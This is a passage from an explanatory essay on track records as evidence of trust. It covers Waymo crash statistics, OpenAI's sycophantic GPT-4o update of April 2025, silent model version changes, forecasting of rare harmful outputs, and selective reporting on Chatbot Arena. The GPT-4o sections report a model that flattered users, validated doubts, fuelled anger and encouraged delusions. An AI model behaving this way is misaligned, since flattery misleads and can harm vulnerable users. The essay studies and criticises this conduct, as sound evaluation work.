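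The estimate for the most serious crashes has risen. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that it was 85% in the second peer-reviewed paper, at 56.7 million miles. It was 92% at 170 million miles, and in June Waymo (2026) gave 94% at 220 million. The latest figure is 95%. There are so few of these crashes that one more or less changes the percentage noticeably, so the change from 94% to 95% does not show that the cars have improved.

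The fleet avoids some kinds of crash better than others. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected of human drivers. It also had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcycles. But it had only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, 88 against an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of its injury crashes. One likely reason is that a car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind, although Waymo does not publish who was at fault. The fleet had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

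In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. But its cars have driven only 8.6 million miles there, so by the rule of three, a record of zero gives an upper bound of about 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. On the Atlanta data alone, the cars could be worse than people at avoiding serious injuries. In Los Angeles, where they have driven 67 million miles, a record of zero gives a bound of 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15, which is good evidence that they are better.

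Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category but gives no separate rate for them, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in their calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths. Supporting the same claim would take about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two.

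### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A 2021 order requires operators of automated vehicles to report even very minor contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour. Human drivers rarely call the police about such bumps, so comparing all crashes would be unfair to Waymo, and the company compares the more serious ones instead.

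The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of distance driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on the types of road that its cars use, and leave out freeways, where the fleet has driven relatively little. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, where taxis spend much of their time, so the researchers weight the human rate in each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. The resulting human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so a single national average would be misleading.

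The benchmark also has to allow for human crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury rate accordingly. This correction is the easiest part of the method to challenge, because the estimate is national, although reporting varies between places, and it has no proper margin of error. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%, compared with 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

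A less obvious choice is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Waymo's fleet is like one of those drivers, because its mileage total excludes the other vehicle's miles. Comparing Waymo's crash rate with the number of human crashes divided by total human mileage would therefore make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

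Outsiders can download the miles driven in each city, the federal report number and category of every crash, the benchmark comparisons, and the distribution of human and Waymo driving across small areas. They can then repeat the calculation or change an assumption. A revision log records changes to the data and methods. For example, according to the September 2025 notes (Waymo, 2025), the website had begun to focus on the most serious outcomes. That choice tends to favour Waymo, because the first peer-reviewed paper found a reduction of only 55% in all police-reported crashes. The files still include the rates for minor crashes.

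### Criticisms and replies

The most important outside check is a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. IIHS researchers read the federal crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than accepting Waymo's categories. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own.

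The results varied by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though on a small sample. The study is also not fully independent, because it relied on crash reports that Waymo filed and mileage that Waymo volunteered. It could not assess other companies in the same way, because they do not have to publish their driverless mileage. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, considers the present reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

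*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types, since a type that has become much rarer should make up a smaller share of the total. Its results agree in direction with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The method cannot show how often the cars crash, but it provides some support that does not depend on Waymo's mileage.

Some critics also argue, according to Infobae, that comparing a new car full of sensors with an average fleet, including old cars and distracted drivers, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and that these are only about a quarter of all crashes, so it could not explain a reduction of 82%. Waymo also points to a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re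 in collaboration with Waymo, which included a separate comparison with drivers of recent car models. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of those newer cars, and 88% and 92% fewer than all drivers.

This answers the objection about old cars, but the comparison still includes distracted and drunk drivers, who also drive new cars. Waymo would like to compare its fleet with sober, attentive people but says nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The average driver is the right standard for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because that is who the taxis would replace. The same figures are less useful to a careful driver choosing between a Waymo and their own car.

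The record also covers a limited range of conditions. The five cities have little snow, the published comparison excludes freeways, and Waymo does not adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' restriction to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The cars can also get advice from remote staff in confusing situations. Waymo responds that an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. That may well be true, but the record reflects the cars, maps and staff working together, and it would not carry over to the same software without the maps and staff.

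Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the broader criticism that dashboards of aggregate results can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae. Waymo could reply that it has disclosed far more than it had to, including minor crashes, but even complete crash statistics omit failures that do not cause a crash.

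### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. In December Waymo filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles, which required a software update rather than a repair visit.

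Waymo says nobody was hurt, so the fault did not appear in the crash record. NHTSA's order defines a crash by physical contact, so a car that illegally passes a school bus without touching anything adds crash-free miles to the total. Nobody could have found the fault in the files on Waymo's site, and more miles would not have revealed it there until a car hit a child. People found it by watching specifically for illegal passes.

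The crash record could still be right despite this case, because a car can break a law that protects children and still injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The published figures also don't show whether Waymo's cars pass school buses more or less often than people do, since the human benchmark, too, covers only crashes. But a low injury rate was not enough to conclude that the cars drive well in every situation. Waymo comes close to drawing that conclusion in its answer to a question about unusual situations, where it argues that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars could not handle many of the challenges people meet. Cars that handle many challenges can still fail at others. Stopped school buses with children around them account for a tiny part of all driving, so a fault confined to them can persist while the overall rate stays excellent.

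Austin's school district said that five of the 19 violations happened in November, after Waymo had told it about software changes meant to solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that the usual models of software reliability assume that repairs work. They thought the only apparent way to become confident in a repair was to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. This is slow when faults rarely cause errors, and they cite data from large computer systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

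### Miles driven by earlier software

Waymo's total combines many versions of its software and several generations of hardware, so the first of the five conditions, that the system in use is the one that produced the record, is only partly met. The same problem arises when a developer updates a chatbot without notice, but chatbot developers rarely publish usage by date.

Waymo defends the pooled total on several grounds. Most of the miles are recent. The fleet had driven 170.7 million by December 2025, so more than a third of the record comes from the first half of 2026. Splitting the data would make each estimate less precise, and researchers studying safety technology routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of, say, emergency braking. Waymo also says that it tests every new release against set criteria before putting it on the road. It sees the pooled record as a measure of how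 much good the service has done so far, and uses the tests to judge whether the next release is safe.

The distinction is sound, but it means that trust in the current version depends partly on test results that the public cannot check in the way it can check crashes. The record does provide indirect evidence about those tests, because a company's process probably works if it has produced a series of safe releases. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who starts with no knowledge of the success rate and sees *n* successes in *n* attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe releases that is 11/12, so the eleventh has a one in twelve chance of being unsafe. They considered even this optimistic, because it assumes that each new release resembles the earlier ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces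 of software are. Unlike most small changes to a bridge or an engine, a small change to software can completely alter how it behaves in some situations.

The size of the fleet solves part of the problem. At 4 million miles a week, one version covers 16 million miles in four weeks if the whole fleet uses it. Human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes over that distance, so it would soon be clear if a version had lost most of Waymo's advantage. Human drivers would have between three and four serious-injury crashes, so four weeks without one would barely show that the version is better than people. The expected number of deaths is below 0.2, so a month of driving provides almost no evidence about the risk of death.

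Waymo says it will be able to analyse shorter periods as its mileage grows. The fleet already drives enough for a shorter-period analysis of injury crashes to be worthwhile, and publishing one would let outsiders see whether the latest versions perform as well as the long record suggests.

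## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a fault that testing before release missed

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. Users' complaints revealed the fault within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after the rollout started. Complaints can reveal a fault this quickly because a chatbot's developer can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in two days, whereas Waymo needs weeks of driving by its fleet to learn whether a new software version is worse.

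OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. The software developer Willison (2025) called the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin". He compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good postmortem of a service outage. In it, the company described how it trains and tests updates, which outsiders had known little about.

### What changed, and what OpenAI checked

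OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. For each update, engineers first train the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

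The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of a user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

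Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. Safety evaluations, which can block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users but also included questions about suicide and health. Expert staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Finally, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which compare the ratings and usage of a small share of users given the new version with everyone else's, and the users who got the new version seemed to like it.

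None of the release checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Company researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. According to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), people were noticing excessive and inappropriate praise by the weekend. OpenAI was also concerned because the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

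### Why good ratings hid the fault

OpenAI used user ratings both to help train the update and, in A/B tests, to help decide whether to approve it. If flattery gets higher ratings, training on ratings produces more flattery, and a test based on ratings counts the flattery as an improvement. Jacovi and Miller require an evaluation that an unfit system would fail before trust is justified, but in this test the fault could raise the score.

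Users also rate a single reply at the moment they read it. If the chatbot encourages someone to quit a job, that person may rate the reply highly and regret quitting months later. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

The way OpenAI chose the update probably made this worse, because picking the most popular of several versions favours whichever one gained most from flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, describes engineers creating many versions and trying out the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

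The update had good results, but some testers had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision. By its account, the testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour did find HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, and that management released it anyway to prioritise engagement.

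The two versions conflict on whether the testers had identified the fault. If they had, OpenAI's otherwise candid account omits an important fact. The investigation relies at least partly on employees' recollections, and no published document shows which version is correct. In both versions, favourable user data outweighed the testers' judgement.

### Whether OpenAI changed its process

OpenAI said it would block a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and list their known limitations.

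Later evidence is mostly about how the models behave. OpenAI says GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default, gives sycophantic answers less than a third as often as earlier versions (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*). *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested the two models independently. Another language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and research assistants copied its messages into the ChatGPT website by hand. Over fourteen conversations of twenty turns each, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The sample was small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately.

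*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test based on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers replayed parts of these conversations to newer models and had a language model score the replies. GPT-4o was sycophantic in 35.5% of cases and GPT-5.4 in about 21%, roughly the same as GPT-4o's predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. Replies that encouraged delusions fell more sharply, from 50.3% with GPT-4o to 15.6% with GPT-5.4, well below GPT-4 Turbo's 32.3%. The automated scorer agreed with human judgements 77.9% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

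These results do not show whether a tester's unease can now stop a release, because OpenAI makes such decisions in private. GPT-4o's later history suggests that the company still found it hard to overrule users' preferences. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* says that OpenAI tried to retire the model in August 2025, after reports of psychotic episodes among users, but restored it for paying subscribers when other users protested. OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026, giving declining traffic as the official reason. The Wall Street Journal reported that company officials had also said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

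### A track record belongs to a version

The April update replaced one model with another under the same name. Anyone who already trusted GPT-4o had based that trust on the record of a different version, so the first of the five conditions no longer held. The version OpenAI restored in the rollback also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou had already measured changes of this kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4, because the June version did not follow the instruction and replied only yes or no.

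GPT-4 also seemed to become worse at programming. On fifty easy problems, the share of its answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which the automatic checker rejected. Other changes were improvements. GPT-4 directly answered 5% of a set of sensitive questions in June, down from 21% in March, and became harder to trick into answering them.

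All 500 numbers in the study were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, after many readers had taken the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was not. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. All four versions usually answered without doing the calculation. Some listed the possible divisors but stated a conclusion without dividing by any.

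A test of only prime numbers cannot distinguish mathematical ability from a tendency to answer "prime". A model that always says "prime" scores 100%, and one that always says "composite" scores zero, although both would score 50% on an equal mix of the two. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference between ability and behaviour to how developers build chatbots. Models acquire their abilities in initial training, which takes months and which developers do not repeat, whereas later adjustments are cheap and frequent and mainly change how a model behaves. The programming test had a similar flaw, because it did not check whether the code was correct without its formatting marks.

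The criticism refutes the claim that GPT-4 had lost an ability, but the change could still cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor note that an update can break a company's product if it depends on GPT-4, and that it is little comfort that a differently worded prompt would fix it. A track record describes past behaviour, so it goes out of date when a model's behaviour changes, even if its abilities do not. The episode also shows the value of publishing test methods. Chen and colleagues had published their questions and the models' answers, which allowed two critics to find the flaw and run the missing half of the test.

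Some apparent changes are only noise, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes checking any such measurement by first comparing two samples from an unchanged model, which should show no difference. A later edition of Chen and colleagues' study made a similar comparison. According to Kaplan, answers from the same version differed in 2.8% or 7.0% of cases, far too little to explain the reversal on prime numbers.

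Kaplan also found that letting a model reason before it answers can hide a change in its behaviour. He trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a record made with reasoning on may not apply to the model they run.

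Developers disclose more about versions to programmers than to ordinary users. Programmers can select a dated snapshot of some models that will stay the same, although in 2023 OpenAI kept each snapshot for only a few months. Other model names always refer to the latest version. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 under one of these names in October 2025 and compared the results with another researcher's from August. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour on the same fourteen prompts. By October, the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two dates, so a difference in the test is unlikely to explain the reversal.

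People who use the ChatGPT website see a product name and can read release notes, but OpenAI admitted that these notes said too little about its changes in April 2025. Kirgis and colleagues and Kaplan report that developers still change models without renaming them. The website also adds its own instructions and filters. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface (API) as on the website, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

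### Rare failures at scale

The flattery in the April update was common, and even a modest test for it would probably have found it. Other failures are so rare that a test can look for them and still find nothing. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 100,000 uses. The chance that this happens at least once in a test of 10,000 prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 uses, about nine out of ten tests of 10,000 prompts would miss it, but it would occur about 10,000 times in a billion uses. By the 3/*n* rule from the discussion of Waymo's record, a clean test of 10,000 prompts rules out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. There could still be about 300,000 harmful answers in a billion uses.

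Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look for warning signs in tests that find no failure. A prompt that produces a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one if the researchers asked it thousands of times. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, and estimate it by repeating the prompt or by reading the probabilities the model gives to particular words. A few prompts usually carry most of the risk, so the researchers study how the probability for the riskiest prompt grows with the number of prompts. Calling that probability *p* and the number of prompts *n*, they found that in many cases

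−log *p* ≈ *C* · *n*^(−*c*)

where *C* and *c* are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

As an invented example of the forecast, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The exponent would then be about 2.7 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, a chance of one in 460, and about 1.8 for the riskiest of 100,000, a chance of one in 60. A behaviour that never appeared in the test would be easy to produce with the riskiest prompt in actual use.

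Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models that are now several generations old. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, which suggests that some forecasts were very wrong. A simpler statistical method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

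These errors are acceptable for an early warning but too large for a safety guarantee. The largest deployments the researchers simulated had about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, but going from 10,000 prompts to a billion uses is a 100,000-fold increase. They expect the method to extend that far but have not shown that it does. The method also assumes that people will keep asking the same kinds of question, but attackers adapt to a model's defences. Someone also has to choose which behaviour to forecast, so the method would not have helped OpenAI in April 2025 unless someone had thought to apply it to sycophancy.

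### Watching real use

Monitoring can find problems that nobody thought to test for, and it covers the questions users actually ask. Jones and colleagues suggest using their method for monitoring, to estimate from the riskiest prompts seen so far how much longer a model can run at low risk. But users' conversations are private, and there are far too many for people to read.

Anthropic's answer is Clio, a system it described in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out details that could identify the user. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that represent too few people, checks the remaining descriptions for private information, and arranges them under broader headings. Anthropic's analysts can then see that many people are asking for help with, say, a certain kind of job application,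 without reading anyone's messages.

The same protection makes rare failures harder to see. In a sample of a million conversations, a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 would appear about ten times, which may be too few to form a separate group. Grouping conversations by topic also reveals little about how well the model answered. To find sycophancy, an analyst would have to ask the summarising model whether each reply flattered the user, and the model might misjudge some replies.

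Developers publish some of what they learn from real use. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that 70% of consumer use of ChatGPT was unrelated to work, and Anthropic publishes reports on the economic tasks people give its models. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found few public sources beyond such reports and noted that independent evaluators must take them at face value. Outsiders cannot check which conversations a company left out or how often its software misclassified them. The reports also deal mainly with what people use chatbots for, so they contain little about how often the chatbots fail. OpenAI did report that its newer models follow safety rules in 99% of long conversations about self-harm, up from 86%, but according to Tom's Hardware, those conversations were simulated.

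Outsiders who want real conversations have to ask users for them. Moore and colleagues studied 18 participants whose conversations came from a collection of 391,562 messages. The collection is enough to show how harmful conversations develop, but it cannot be used to estimate how common they are, because the researchers sought out people who had come to harm. It also revealed a weakness in ordinary tests, most of which use short conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to conversations in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

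Only OpenAI can say how often this happens among all its users, unless someone with legal authority demands the records. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June 2026. The subpoena covers records on sycophancy and user retention, which could help show whether OpenAI's testers had identified the fault before the April 2025 release.

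## Chatbot Arena: open voting and selective reporting

Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots, relies on evidence similar to OpenAI's private user ratings. It asks members of the public which of two answers they prefer and ranks models from all the major developers by the results. It began in 2023 as a project of the research organisation LMSYS. The operators later formed a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in early 2026.

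### From votes to scores

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the voting screen. A visitor types a question and sees two answers, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, calling a tie or rejecting both. The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway the voter.

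A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each chatbot *i* a positive strength *π*ᵢ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ)

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Arena then converts them to scores *s* on the logarithmic scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

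P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ)/400))

In the week of 12 to 18 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the text leaderboard with 1525 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1507, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The 18-point gap gives Argon an expected win rate of 52.6% against Opus. The model in 30th place had 1476 points, and Argon would beat it only 57% of the time. Models many places apart can therefore differ only slightly in quality.

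The leaderboard seemed trustworthy for good reasons. It has far more observers than any laboratory study, with over 82 million votes so far. People keep asking new questions, so a developer cannot simply train a model on the answers to a fixed test. The operators also publish their code and some of their data. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), they promised to release 100,000 votes and described their checks on vote quality, in which the public largely agreed with expert raters.

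The voters' questions may not resemble those of other users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed criticism of the leaderboard, observes that software developers are overrepresented among its users. One sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so a lawyer who wants a model to check long contracts would learn little from the ranking.

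### What voters reward

Votes record people's preferences, which depend partly on how answers are presented. In *Does style matter?* (August 2024), LMSYS tried to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. The ranking changed when LMSYS controlled for answer length and for formatting such as headings and lists.

Style control works by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form, with *β* for the logarithm of a model's strength and *x* for a feature of its answer, such as length, the log-odds that *i* wins are

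ln(P / (1 − P)) = *β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ + *γ*(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)

The software estimates *γ* and the strengths together from all the votes. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, *γ* captures that advantage, and *β* shows how a model would do against an answer of the same length. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone to the features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the operators used the same technique in May 2026 to correct two biases in a new source of votes. Voters had favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

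Style control cannot settle whether voters are wrong to like a certain style, since a longer answer may win because it contains more useful information. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses about 137,000 votes from a French government-backed arena, makes this point about the original style control. In the French data, bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable association with winning. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports on a small separate arena, where the correlation between a model's typical answer length and its rating fell from 0.78 to 0.72 after style control. This is weak evidence that the adjustment fails, because the arena had only ten models and those that wrote more may also have been better.

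Style control also corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. Flattery, which users' ratings rewarded in the GPT-4o update, can occur without changing an answer's length or formatting.

### Private tests and the Llama 4 variant

Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering two million votes and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of its models unusually rarely. They disclose this interest, and much of their argument rests on figures that others can check.

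The researchers' main finding was that some developers had been testing many unreleased variants under anonymous labels, with no obligation to publish the scores. The researchers collected about 5,800 votes from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta and ten to Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for images. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker. Meta's count may also be unusually high because the company was preparing to release Llama 4.

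When Llama 4 came out in April 2025, the leaderboard listed a variant called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customised to appeal to human voters and which differed from the model people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the operators' statement that Meta should have made this clearer and that its interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". The operators published more than 2,000 of the variant's contests, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to update their rules. Anyone who had chosen Llama 4 for its score had relied on another system's record, so the first of the five conditions was not met.

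### The best of 27

Private testing can mislead people even if the developer releases exactly the variant that scored best. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, with a true score *s*. Each measured score differs from *s* by chance, because it comes from a limited number of votes, and the typical size of this error is the standard error *σ*. If the developer publishes only the highest of *n* scores, the expected result is

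E(published score) = *s* + *c*ₙ*σ*

where *c*ₙ is the average maximum of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested | Expected inflation, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Gemini 4 Argon's score in October had a margin of error of 9 points. If this is the usual 95% interval, the standard error is about 4.6 points. Picking the best of 27 equally good variants with the same margin would then raise the reported score by about 9 points through chance alone. The models in second and tenth place that week were only 13 points apart.

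Reporting only the best result also makes the margin of error unreliable. A single test has a 2.5% chance of producing an interval entirely above the true score. With 27 tests, the chance that the best one does is 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about 50%.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect of selective reporting by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a developer who is allowed to discard the lower score benefits from this noise.

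The dispute over the size of the effect is harder to follow because the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the text, testing 20 variants in a simulation raised the best score by about 50 points, but a summary box gives about 100 points for ten. Arena objects that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants to differ, and that a large gain requires a better model. The second point is partly right, since a developer who finds and releases a better variant has not inflated its score. But "better" here means better at winning votes, and Meta's customised variant shows how much a model that wins votes can differ from the product people receive.

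Arena estimates an inflation of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives about 13 points for 50 variants, using Argon's margin of error adjusted to 3,000 votes. The effect of chance alone is therefore modest, but large enough to change the order near the top.

Publishing the scoring formula does not solve this problem. Anyone who runs the public code on the public votes will get the same inflated score, because the error arises when the developer chooses which result to release. Singh and colleagues found that the operators removed private contests from the data they published. A score of 1500 with a standard error of 5 is a fair estimate if only one variant was tested. If it is the best of 27 equal variants, the true score is probably nearer 1490. A reader needs to know the number of unpublished attempts to tell these cases apart. Ideally, the developer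 would publish all the scores, because their spread would help show how much the variants really differed.

### Unequal access to the questions

Testing more variants also gives a developer more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Some companies' models appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Developers who serve their own models also see every question users ask those models.

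These questions are useful for training because many of them recur. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of training examples that came from Arena (0%, 30% or 70%). On 500 difficult Arena questions, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a model from Meta, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not improve.

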